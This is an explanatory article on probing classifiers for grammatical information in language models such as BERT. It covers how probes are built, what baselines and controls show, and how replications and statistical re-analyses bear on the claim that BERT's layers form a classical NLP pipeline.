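# Replicating probing studies of linguistic structure in language models, and using them as reference points

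## What a probe measures, and what repeating a probing study means

A language model is a neural network that learns, from large amounts of text, to predict missing or upcoming words. The network represents each sentence as long lists of numbers. Probing tests whether these numbers carry grammatical information, such as which words are nouns or subjects, even though nobody designed them to. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a linguistic label from the numbers, then measures how often the probe is right on sentences left out of its training. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea back to at least 2015, when researchers trained such classifiers on fixed word vectors.

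Most of the famous probing results concern BERT, which Google released in 2018. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, observe that what the field knows about how models encode linguistic information still comes mainly from BERT and GPT-2, although newer models differ in architecture, training objective and amount of training text. Researchers now use the old results as reference findings, either to set expectations for a new model or to check new code. How far researchers can rely on them depends on what a probe measures and on what happened when people repeated the studies.

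### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3 splitting "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, that depends on the token but not on the words around it. A stack of layers then recomputes every token's vector in turn, and each layer uses a mechanism called attention to mix in information from other tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. BERT-base has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state; BERT-large, according to *Derivational Probing* (2025), has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers. Researchers usually count the starting vectors as layer 0, so BERT-base has 13 vectors per token to probe.

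The other tokens a layer can draw on depend on the type of model. BERT is an encoder, so each token's vector can reflect words on both sides. GPT-2 and Llama are decoders, so a token's vector can reflect the words to its left but not those to its right. The difference matters for probing. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) discusses a sentence that begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "china today" is the name of a television network. The words that show this come after the name, so the hidden state of "today" can reflect them in an encoder but not in a decoder, however good the decoder is.

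Models also differ in depth. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) lists GPT-J, a decoder with six billion parameters, as having 28 layers of 4,096 numbers each. Layer 6 is halfway up BERT-base but about a fifth of the way up GPT-J. Comparisons between models therefore tend to use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers.

### The labels

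The same few linguistic tasks recur throughout the probing literature. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) puts them into a common format, and most of the examples below come from that paper.

| Task | What the probe must predict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The class of a single word | "brand" in "a global brand" is a noun |
| Constituents | The type of a phrase | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase |
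| Dependencies | The grammatical relation between two words | in "Atmosphere is always fun", "Atmosphere" is the subject of "fun" |
| Named entities | The kind of thing a name refers to | "Disney" is an organisation |
| Semantic roles | Who does what to whom | in "Mary pushed John", Mary is the pusher |
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | "Disney" and a later "it" do |

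Part of speech, constituents and dependencies belong to syntax, while semantic roles and coreference are closer to meaning. The labels come from collections of text that linguists have annotated by hand, such as OntoNotes.

The common format, called edge probing, makes the tasks easier than their names suggest. The researcher marks one or two spans of text, and the probe predicts the label using only the vectors inside them. A probe for constituents is therefore given the phrases and only has to label them. Its score does not show how well a parser built on the same vectors would do, and researchers who make the probe find the phrases too should not expect to reproduce the old scores.

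### One probe from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 6 of BERT-base carries part-of-speech information. The researcher freezes the model, which keeps its weights as the original training left them. Otherwise, as Tenney, Das and Pavlick point out, training on the probing task could rearrange the encoder's vectors to suit that task, and the result would no longer describe the original model.

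Next the researcher runs a labelled sentence through the model and saves the layer-6 vector for one word, say "brand", together with its label, "noun". If the tokenizer has split the word, the researcher has to reduce several vectors to one. Li and Subramani keep the vector of the last piece, while Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, average all the pieces. Papers tend to mention this choice only briefly, but anyone repeating the work has to copy it.

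Thousands of such pairs make up the training set for the probe. In the simplest case the probe is linear:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, $W$ is a table of weights with one row per label, $b$ holds one constant per label, and $g$ turns the resulting label scores into a prediction. With 17 parts of speech and 768 numbers per vector, $W$ has 13,056 entries. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. The researcher then tests the probe on held-out sentences, repeats the process with a new probe for each other layer, and plots test score against layer.

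Li and Subramani drew such curves for 25 models. In English, their linear probes recovered inflection (plural or singular, past or present) with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer. Accuracy on the lexeme, the dictionary word behind a form such as "walked", started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth. A flat curve is easy to tell from a falling one, but peaks are harder to read because probes on different layers often give the same answer for nearly every word. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, trained 13 single-layer part-of-speech probes on each of two BERT models. All 26 probes gave the right tag for 85% of the test tokens, so every difference between layers came from the remaining 1,720.

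### What a high score shows

A high score shows that a classifier of this kind can decode the label from these vectors, but judging whether a score is high requires a baseline. Belinkov makes this point with a hypothetical probe that scores 87.8. Tenney, Xia and colleagues provided a baseline by training the same probe on BERT-base's starting vectors, which contain no context. They measured F1, which penalises both missed and wrong labels and here runs from 0 to 100. For part of speech, the probe scored 88.4 without context and 96.7 with it, so most of the score came from the word itself. For constituents, it scored 68.4 without context and 86.7 with it.

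An untrained network is a second useful baseline. In Merchant and colleagues' experiments, a BERT with random weights scored about 71 on constituents, compared with 60 for word vectors alone and 84 for the trained model. Part of what looks like learned phrase structure is therefore available whenever a network, trained or not, combines neighbouring words. A capable probe can also memorise its training words, which researchers test for using control tasks with random labels.

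A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the information may be missing or may be encoded in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

Neither result shows whether the model uses the information. The researcher trains the probe after the model is finished, on labels the model never received, and never examines the model's own predictions. Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier error analyses had found that such models often rely on shortcuts such as shared words instead of syntax. Yet the probe scores for syntax dropped by about two points at most, so the information was still there whether or not the model used it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that syntax probes fail to explain how well models do on tests of grammar, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, repeats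 the warning that decoding a property from a model does not show that the model depends on it. A sentence such as "BERT's middle layers encode syntax" is best read as "a probe can recover syntactic labels from BERT's middle layers".

### Three kinds of repetition

Researchers have not agreed on terms for repeating a study. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, compared definitions from six sources and found them incompatible; one professional body had at some point swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated". A popular scheme, which *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) adopted, sorts studies by whether the data and the analysis stay the same. This scheme fits probing poorly because the model is the object of study, and the scheme has no category for studies that change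 it. It is more useful to ask whether the model and the claim stay the same.

Reproduction means getting the published numbers again from the same model, data and method. Before studying fine-tuning, Merchant and colleagues did this for BERT-base, using the tasks, probe and procedure of Tenney, Xia and colleagues. The original study reported two versions of each score, one from a learned weighted average of all layers and one from the top layer concatenated with the initial embeddings.

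| Task (F1) | Original, layers averaged | Original, top layer | Merchant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.7 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| Constituents | 86.7 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Dependencies | 95.1 | 93.0 | 95.5 |
| Named entities | 96.2 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| Semantic roles | 91.3 | 89.4 | 92.9 |
| Coreference | 90.2 | 88.7 | 95.7 |

Merchant and colleagues call their scores consistent with those of the original study. That is clearly right for named entities but hard to accept for coreference, because the new score is 5.5 points above the higher of the two old ones, and they put the variation between probing runs at ±0.5. Two of the four authors had worked on the original study, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference.

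Mismatches of this size are common in the wider field. Belz and colleagues gathered 513 pairs of original and rerun scores, and only 77 pairs matched exactly. Of the rest, about a quarter differed by more than 5%. They also describe four teams that reran the same essay-scoring system and found similarly large deviations, but only one team called the reproduction a failure. Calling a rerun "consistent" therefore tells readers little unless the report states how large a difference it accepts.

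Replication means testing the same claim on the same model with new runs, new data or a new analysis. In the best-known case, the claim is that BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing system, from parts of speech up to coreference. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined it with a probe that also took account of token position, training round and random seed, and concluded that the neat separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". The numbers in the original paper could all still be correct. Changing only the test sentences can also change the result. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested syntax probes for BERT-type models on grammatical sentences made of invented words, and with one type of probe the average share of syntactic links recovered fell by 15.4 points.

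A generalisation test checks whether a claim holds for a different model, language or label scheme. De Vries and colleagues repeated edge probing on a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. They found roughly the same order of tasks, but the multilingual model's most informative layers came consistently earlier. Their study changed the model, the language and the annotated texts together. This doesn't weaken the finding that the order carried over, but if the order had not appeared, it would have been difficult to say which change was responsible.

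It also matters which findings a replication reproduces, because a layer curve can reappear without the explanation originally given for it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a study of how models plan rhymes, recovered the shape of a published curve on open models, but none of its probes found the internal features that the original study had described. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, uses a related distinction between getting similar values again and reaching the same conclusion when the set-up varies.

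### Three uses of a reference finding

The least demanding use is to check new code. Someone who has written a probing program first runs it on BERT-base and checks whether it reproduces the published score. For this purpose, the score only needs to be correct, well described and reported with its normal variation. It can be useful even if it reflects only memorised words, as long as the same procedure always produces it.

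A score used as a baseline must also come from the same set-up as the score it is compared with, so a published baseline is safe to use only after the new code has reproduced it. Merchant and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with their own BERT-base scores, and on coreference the fine-tuned models scored between 0.5 and 1.2 points lower. If they had used the published score of 90.2 as the baseline, this small loss would have looked like a gain of more than four points.

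The third use is to supply a hypothesis, for example that a new model should show the same order of layers as BERT. Li and Subramani use the older layer studies this way, as a source of questions that they then test by measurement. Treating the hypothesis as a standard, so that a model that departs from it counts as odd, requires evidence from more than one network. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) cautions that a pattern found in one small model need not recur even in a model that differs only in its random starting weights, with the same architecture and the same training text in the same order. BERT and a current decoder differ in far more than starting weights. For example, Li and Subramani list about 12.6 billion tokens of training text for BERT and 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 8B.

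Some properties are more consistent across models than others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes several ways two models might correspond, including what a component does, when it appears in training and where it sits in the network. He tested this on attention heads (the units that carry out attention) that attend to the preceding token, using nine random seeds for each of four small Pythia models. In all the models, the heads appeared at nearly the same point in training, after roughly two billion tokens, but their position in the network varied considerably more. BERT's layer results are claims about position, the less stable property in this test, although probe curves may behave differently from attention patterns in small decoders.

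However, there is evidence that the vectors of different models can have a good deal in common. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred probes for sentiment and answer correctness between models, across 110 pairs from five families, by fitting a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's. How well the probes transferred depended on the text used to fit the map. Each pair still needed its own map, and the study tested whether a property can be read out, which leaves open whether it peaks at the same relative depth.

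A failure also means something different in each use. If new code does not reproduce the published BERT score, the fault lies in the code, an undocumented detail or the published number, all of which can be checked. If a new decoder does not show BERT's layer order, the decoder may be different, the order may have been a product of the probe, or it may have held only for that one BERT model. Distinguishing these explanations requires controls on the original probe, repeated runs on BERT, and tests on models that differ from it in one respect at a time.

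## The layer-by-layer studies of BERT that later work is compared with

Three 2019 studies of BERT are the main source of the expectation that a model's lower layers carry word classes, its middle layers syntax and its upper layers meaning. Niu and colleagues, who dispute this layered picture, write that specialists and people who build applications with BERT now widely accept it. Tenney, Das and Pavlick measured how deep in the network eight kinds of label become readable. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, probed every layer separately. Hewitt and Manning, in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole syntax trees. The three studies used different probes, labels and ideas of what it means for information to be "at" a layer, but later papers often cite them as if they had found the same thing.

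### The ordering in earlier models

The idea is slightly older than BERT. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) trained language models of three designs on the same text: an LSTM, which reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward; a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words within a fixed window; and a Transformer, the attention-based design that BERT also uses. Each model had a left-to-right half and a right-to-left half, and the researchers joined their vectors.

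They then tested every layer in three ways. A linear probe for parts of speech did best at a low layer in each model, the first in the LSTM, the second of six in the Transformer and the third of sixteen in the convolutional network. A linear probe for constituents did best at the same layer or a higher one.

The coreference test needed no training. In each of 904 sentences containing a pronoun, the researchers looked at the earlier nouns that agreed with the pronoun in number and picked the one whose vector was most similar to the pronoun's. This method found the right noun in 52 to 57% of cases at the best layers, near the top, compared with 47% for a rule that takes the first noun that agrees in number.

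Peters and colleagues also let several language-processing systems learn how much weight to give each layer. The largest weights always went to layers below the top, which the researchers attributed to the top layers specialising in predicting words. The 2019 studies therefore began with a hypothesis about BERT, although BERT learns by filling in masked words and had not been part of the earlier comparison.

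### Two ways of locating a task

Tenney, Das and Pavlick studied frozen BERT-base and BERT-large models. Six of their eight tasks covered parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. The other two, semantic proto-roles and relation classification, are further from grammar. Semantic proto-roles are properties of a participant in an event, such as whether the person who "endorsed" a strategy was aware of doing so. Relation classification means identifying how two things are connected, such as water pressure causing a burst.

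The probe came from the edge-probing study by Tenney, Xia and colleagues. It uses a learned weighted average to reduce each marked span to one vector, joins the vectors if there are two spans, and passes the result through a small two-layer network. This makes it somewhat more powerful than a linear probe, so a new study that uses linear probes will probably get different scores.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick used two measurements instead of the obvious procedure of training one probe per layer and seeing which did best. They rejected that procedure because information about a span may be spread across several layers, and because higher layers may discard information that lower layers held.

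In the first, the probe sees all the layers at once, as a weighted average:

$$\mathbf{h}_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)}\,\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(a)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $L$ is the number of layers. The softmax function turns the trainable numbers $a$ into positive weights $s^{(\ell)}$ that sum to one, and $\gamma$ rescales the result. These are the mixing weights, and each task has its own set, which training adjusts together with the probe. Their centre of gravity is the average layer number under the weights:

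$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s^{(\ell)}$$

With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 on layers 0 to 3, for instance, the centre of gravity is 1.7. A probe for BERT-large that gave all 25 vectors the same weight would have a centre of gravity of 12, exactly halfway up, although no layer mattered more than any other. The researchers therefore also reported how far each set of weights departs from an even spread. The weights can also mislead, because a small weight on a layer with long vectors can contribute as much as a large weight on a layer with short ones.

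The second measurement, cumulative scoring, uses a series of probes. The first sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the whole model. Each step gives a gain, which can be negative:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

$P^{(\ell)}$ is the probe that sees layers 0 to $\ell$. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

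$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Roughly, this is the layer at which the probe first gets an example right. It excludes examples that the probe gets right from layer 0, which don't need context, and examples that it never gets right.

The two measurements also use different data, since the probe learns its mixing weights from the training sentences and the cumulative scores come from held-out ones.

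### How much the expected layer depends on the last score

Suppose a model has four layers, and the cumulative probes score 80, 88, 92, 93 and 93 for layers 0 to 4. (These scores are invented.) The gains are 8, 4, 1 and 0, so the expected layer is

$$\frac{1\cdot 8 + 2\cdot 4 + 3\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 0}{8+4+1+0} = \frac{19}{13} \approx 1.46$$

If only the last score changes, from 93 to 92, the final gain becomes −1 and the expected layer falls from 1.46 to 15/12, or 1.25. If the last score is 94 instead, the expected layer rises to 23/14, or about 1.64. A two-point difference in one score therefore moves the result by almost 0.4 of a layer in a four-layer model. Errors in the middle of the series matter less. Raising the score for layer 2 from 92 to 93 lowers the result only from 1.46 to 1.38.

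The last score has so much influence because its gain is multiplied by the highest layer number, $L$. The denominator is the total gain $G$, which is the last score minus the first. Raising the last score by $\delta$ moves an expected layer $E$ up by $\delta(L-E)/(G+\delta)$, so the same error shifts $E$ more on a task where context helps little, because $G$ is small.

The tasks differ greatly in this respect. These are the scores that Tenney, Xia and colleagues reported for BERT-large with the same kind of probe:

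| Task (F1) | Starting vectors only | All layers averaged | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| Constituents | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Dependencies | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
| Named entities | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Semantic roles | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 |
| Coreference | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
| Proto-roles | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
| Relations | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 |

They put the 95% confidence intervals at about ±1 for proto-roles and ±0.5 or less for the other tasks shown. If constituents and named entities both had an expected layer of 8 in BERT-large, a final score half a point higher would move constituents to about 8.4 and named entities to about 9.5. This probably overstates the real uncertainty a little, because the probes in a series share a test set and their errors partly cancel. But Tenney, Das and Pavlick did see small drops in scores when they added the last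 one or two layers, which they attributed to overfitting. If a replication reports expected layers without repeated runs, readers can't tell a small difference between tasks from noise.

### The reported order

Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported the same progression on both measurements: parts of speech first, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Older language-processing software ran its components in roughly this order, which is why the paper's title includes the word "pipeline".

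Named entities fit the order less well. The paper's abstract places them between parsing and semantic roles, but its results section leaves them out of the sequence and describes a mixed pattern, in which the probe resolves many examples at layer 1 and others only much later. Their expected layer is therefore low, while their mixing weights are skewed slightly towards the high layers. Anyone testing the order on a new model has to decide in advance whether to include named entities in it.

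The last two tasks, relations and proto-roles, can hardly be assigned to particular layers. Their mixing weights were close to even, while those for syntactic tasks were concentrated on a few layers, and their scores improved gradually across nearly all the layers. The researchers left open whether BERT struggles to represent the more semantic properties or whether such properties are harder to localise in any model. In either case, "semantics is in the upper layers" is a poor summary of these two tasks, because an average layer number is of little use when the relevant information is spread over the whole network.

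The two measurements also gave different depths, even where they gave the same order. In BERT-large, the largest gains for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute the early gains to shallow cues, from which a probe can guess many examples, so that it needs deeper layers only for the hard ones. The highest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that still improved the score. A statement such as "BERT resolves dependencies at layer $n$" is therefore unclear unless the writer names the measurement.

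BERT-base gave the same general order as BERT-large. The important layers for a task also sat at about the same relative depth in both models, which the researchers called a "stretching effect". The practice of comparing models by relative depth comes from this result. The evidence is narrow, because the two models share their training text and objective and differ mainly in size. The appendix also covers ELMo, an LSTM with two layers above its word vectors. The first of these layers was the most informative for every task, so this shallow model showed no order.

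In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) confirmed the measurements on BERT-base, but they could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks by changing how much text the test examples spanned.

The original paper claims less than its reputation suggests. Its limitations paragraph describes the work as "exploratory" and notes that it covers only one encoder, so others would have to test how far the trends generalise. It also recommends combining this kind of analysis with studies of behaviour.

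### Sentences that do not follow the order

The order is an average over many examples. To see what happens in individual sentences, Tenney, Das and Pavlick recorded the label that each cumulative probe gave at each layer of BERT-base. Most labels were uninteresting (89% of part-of-speech tags were correct from layer 0), so they selected sentences with more than one label on which the probes' predictions were, on average, uncertain.

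One of these begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". The sentence is about baseball, so "smoked" means "beat soundly" and "toronto" is a team. At first the entity probes label "toronto" as a place. According to the conference poster by Tenney and colleagues, the semantic-role probes identify "toronto" by layer 2 or 3 as the thing being smoked, and the entity label changes from place to organisation between layers 3 and 7. The semantic role is therefore readable before the entity type, though semantic roles supposedly come later in the pipeline.

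The researchers interpret this as the network using the role to correct its earlier classification of the entity. They may be right, but the trace shows only which label became readable first, because they trained the probes separately and no probe receives another's output.

A second example mostly follows the expected order. In the sentence about the television network "china today", the tag of "today" changes from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changes from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5. The probes begin to treat the name as the agent of "blacked out" only in layers 6 to 9. Tenney, Das and Pavlick write that departures from the usual order happen often, but they give only selected examples and no count. These examples are enough to rule out an order that every sentence follows, but not to establish how common the exceptions are.

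### Probing one layer at a time

Jawahar and colleagues used the simpler design, with a separate probe for each of BERT-base's 12 layers. Their labels describe whole sentences. Each probe received the vector of a special marker that BERT places at the start of its input, rather than the vectors of particular words. This marker's vector is supposed to summarise the sentence. The ten tasks, divided into three groups, came from SentEval, an existing test collection. Jawahar and colleagues also probed a BERT with random weights and reported the difference between its results and those of the trained model.

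| Task | Group | Best layer | Score there | Gain over untrained BERT | Layers within one point of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 96.2 | 3.9 | 2–3 |
| Which words occur | Surface | 4 | 69.8 | 69.6 | 4–5 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 13.0 | 2, 5, 6 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 39.5 | 6–9 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped? | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 37.1 | 9–12 |
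| Tense | Semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 28.0 | 5–12 |
| Subject singular or plural | Semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 21.9 | 6–10 |
| Object singular or plural | Semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 21.1 | 4–9 |
| A noun or verb replaced? | Semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 15.3 | 11–12 |
| Two joined clauses swapped? | Semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 28.9 | 9–10 |

Jawahar and colleagues summarized these scores in the claim the paper is best known for, that BERT's bottom layers encode surface features, its middle layers syntactic features, and its top layers semantic features.

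The scores support the first part well. Both surface tasks peak by layer 4 and then fall. By layer 12, a probe for sentence length scores 21.4 points lower on the trained model than on the untrained one. The researchers suggest that training replaces such simple information with something more complex.

The boundary between syntax and semantics is much harder to find. The syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and so do four of the five semantic tasks. The fifth, the replaced-word task, does best at the top. The tense probe scores within a point of its best on eight of the twelve layers, so its peak at layer 9 means very little. The grouping is also debatable, since tense and number are features of English grammar, and Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer who doubted that they count as semantic.

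The same paper also contains a conflicting result. The researchers took short phrases from a standard collection, built a vector for each from its first and last words, and had an algorithm sort the vectors into ten clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the phrase types best at layer 1, with a score of 0.38 on a scale where 0 means no match and 1 means a perfect match. By layer 8 the score had dropped to 0.16. This test therefore places phrase type, a syntactic property, at the bottom of the network.

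The two results are compatible because clustering detects phrase type only if it is one of the main ways the vectors differ, while a trained probe can find it even when other information dominates. Still, a reader who knows only the three-part summary would not expect a syntactic property to stand out most at layer 1.

A test of subject-verb agreement gave better support for the middle layers. Jawahar and colleagues hid the verb and trained a probe on its vector to predict whether it should be singular or plural. With no misleading noun (one of the opposite number) between subject and verb, layer 1 scored 90.9 and the best layer, layer 8, scored 95.7. With one, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", layer 1 fell to 40.4 while layer 8 still reached 75.7. Layer 8's lead over layer 7 grew from 0.2 points with no misleading noun to 3.2 with one and 5.7 with two. They concluded that BERT needs its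 deeper layers for long-distance relations. In the hardest cases, however, with four misleading nouns, even the best layer scored 48.9, which is about chance.

Their last experiment tried to rebuild BERT's sentence vectors from the words plus a code for each word's position. Codes based on the word's place in a syntax tree fitted better than codes based on simple word order, but only from layer 5 upwards. They also fitted better than codes from random trees. The advantage at layer 12 was modest, with an average squared error of 0.0278 for syntax trees and 0.0305 for left-to-right order.

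### Looking for whole trees

The probes described so far assign labels to words, spans or sentences. Hewitt and Manning instead asked whether BERT's vectors contain the complete syntax tree of a sentence. In a dependency tree, every word except the root is attached to another word, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "Mary gave John books", "Mary", "John" and "books" are all attached to "gave", so each is one link from "gave" and two links from the others.

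The structural probe is a single matrix $B$ that transforms all word vectors in the same way. Training looks for a $B$ under which the squared distance between two transformed vectors matches the distance in the tree:

$$d_B(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j)^2 = \big(B(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)\big)^{T}\big(B(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)\big)$$

$$\min_B \sum_{k} \frac{1}{|s_k|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\, d_{T_k}(w_i,w_j) - d_B(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j)^2 \Big|$$

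Here $d_{T_k}$ is the distance in the tree of sentence $k$, and $|s_k|$ is the sentence's length. Dividing by the square of the length keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance worked better than ordinary distance but left the reason for later work. The example sentence suggests a reason. If "gave" sits at the origin and the other three words lie one unit away along perpendicular axes, the squared distances match the distances in the parse tree, which are 1 from "gave" to each other word and 2 between any two of the others. Ordinary distances cannot match them, because two points one unit from "gave" are two units apart only if they lie on opposite sides of it, and three points cannot all be opposite one another.

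To score the probe, the researchers connected the words of each test sentence by the set of links with the smallest total predicted distance, then counted how many of the correct tree's links this recovered. The count ignores each link's direction and grammatical label. A second, similar probe predicted each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its transformed vector, so it could identify the root. The sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection.

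| Vectors | Links recovered (%) | Rank correlation with true distances | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors passed through a random LSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

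English words so often attach to their neighbours that simply linking adjacent words in a chain gets nearly half the links right. A random network scores another eleven points higher. BERT-large's 22.7-point lead over the random network is therefore a better measure of what training contributed than its score of 82.5 alone. That lead is still large, and the probe has no hidden layers that could compute a parse.

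The best layers are a little above the middle, at a relative depth of 0.58 in BERT-base and 0.63 to 0.67 in BERT-large. The information also takes up relatively few dimensions. Accuracy stopped improving once $B$ could use 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 768 in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large.

Hewitt and Manning stress that they tested one strict hypothesis about geometry. They expected a deeper probe to parse more accurately, so BERT's vectors may contain more information about syntax than their score indicates.

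*Derivational Probing* later combined the expected layer with the structural probe. To check its set-up, it first compared its overall curves with those from 2019. The number of recovered links levelled off around the middle layers, as expected, but did not then fall. The study attributes this to its cumulative design, in which the probe for a high layer can also use the layers below. The cumulative scores of Tenney, Das and Pavlick have the same limitation, because the probe can still use information from a lower layer when a higher one has lost it. Only single-layer probes, like those of Jawahar and colleagues and Hewitt and Manning, can show that a property peaks and then fades.

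### Four versions of the claim

People make at least four claims of increasing strength about BERT's layers, and the studies support some better than others. "BERT encodes syntax in its middle layers" and "BERT rediscovers the pipeline" are often presented together as if they meant the same thing.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A probe can decode syntax from BERT | Tenney, Das and Pavlick; Jawahar and colleagues; Hewitt and Manning |
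| Syntax is easiest to decode from the middle layers | Hewitt and Manning; most of the syntactic probes of Jawahar and colleagues |
| Different tasks peak in a fixed order | Tenney, Das and Pavlick, for average positions; Peters and colleagues, for three tasks in earlier models |
| The layers form a pipeline | None of these studies |

The evidence for decodability is strong because three groups found it using different probes and annotations, and in each case the trained model did far better than word vectors alone or a network with random weights. It would be surprising if a new encoder failed this test, and a bug in the code would be the first explanation to check.

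The claim about middle layers depends more on the method. It holds for tree distances and for the sequence of top-level phrases, but performance on the swapped-words task stays near its peak through layer 12, and the clustering test places phrase types in the lowest layers. "Middle" is also broad, ranging from layer 6 to layer 9 of 12 in the probing results. A replication would need to name the syntactic property and say beforehand which layers count as the middle.

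The main source for a fixed order of tasks is a single study, by Tenney, Das and Pavlick, of two closely related models. They ordered the tasks by average position, not by peaks in the strict sense. The place of named entities in this order is uncertain, and two of the eight tasks are spread across the network. Peters and colleagues independently support a shorter sequence, from parts of speech through constituents to coreference, in which neighbouring steps may share a layer. Jawahar and colleagues say their results agree with such a hierarchy, but their scores separate only the surface tasks from the rest. Hewitt and Manning studied syntax alone, so their results cannot support or contradict an order of tasks.

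Showing that BERT works as a pipeline would require evidence that its later stages depend on its earlier ones, not just that they come in order. In the older software, the parser took the part-of-speech tagger's output as its input, so a wrong tag could spoil the parse. To show a similar dependence in BERT, a researcher would have to disturb the part-of-speech information in a lower layer and check whether syntax became harder to recover in higher layers. None of these studies did this. If the researchers' interpretation of the "toronto" sentence is correct, information flowed from the semantic role back to the entity type, which a strict pipeline would not allow.

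## Re-analyses and repeated runs on BERT itself

The 2019 studies presented the order of BERT's layers in tables and charts, and readers judged by eye whether it was there. Niu and colleagues used statistical tests instead. They recalculated the published results of Jawahar and colleagues and Tenney and colleagues, then built a new probe and trained it twenty times per task on BERT-base. Other groups have trained BERT again from scratch, so researchers can check whether the 2019 results hold for BERT in general or only for the one network that Google released.

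### Counting pairs of tasks

Niu and colleagues first tested whether the ten tasks of Jawahar and colleagues really run from surface through syntactic to semantic as the layers get higher. They used Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, which compares two orderings of the same items one pair at a time. One ordering here is the group (surface 1, syntactic 2, semantic 3), and the other is the layer where each task scored best. A pair of tasks agrees if the task from the later group also peaks at the higher layer, and conflicts if it peaks at the lower one. With a correction for ties, the coefficient is

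$$\tau = \frac{A - C}{\sqrt{(N-G)(N-T)}}$$

where $A$ and $C$ count the agreeing and conflicting pairs, $N$ counts all pairs, $G$ counts pairs from the same group, and $T$ counts pairs with the same best layer. A value of 0 means no relation, and −1 means a reversed order.

The ten tasks form 45 pairs. In 14 pairs both tasks come from the same group, and in 5 they share a best layer. Of the 31 pairs from different groups, 24 agree, 3 conflict and 4 tie, so τ is 21/√(31 × 40), or 0.596. The correlation is moderate, but 16 of the 24 agreeing pairs include one of the two surface tasks. Without those tasks, τ falls to 0.269.

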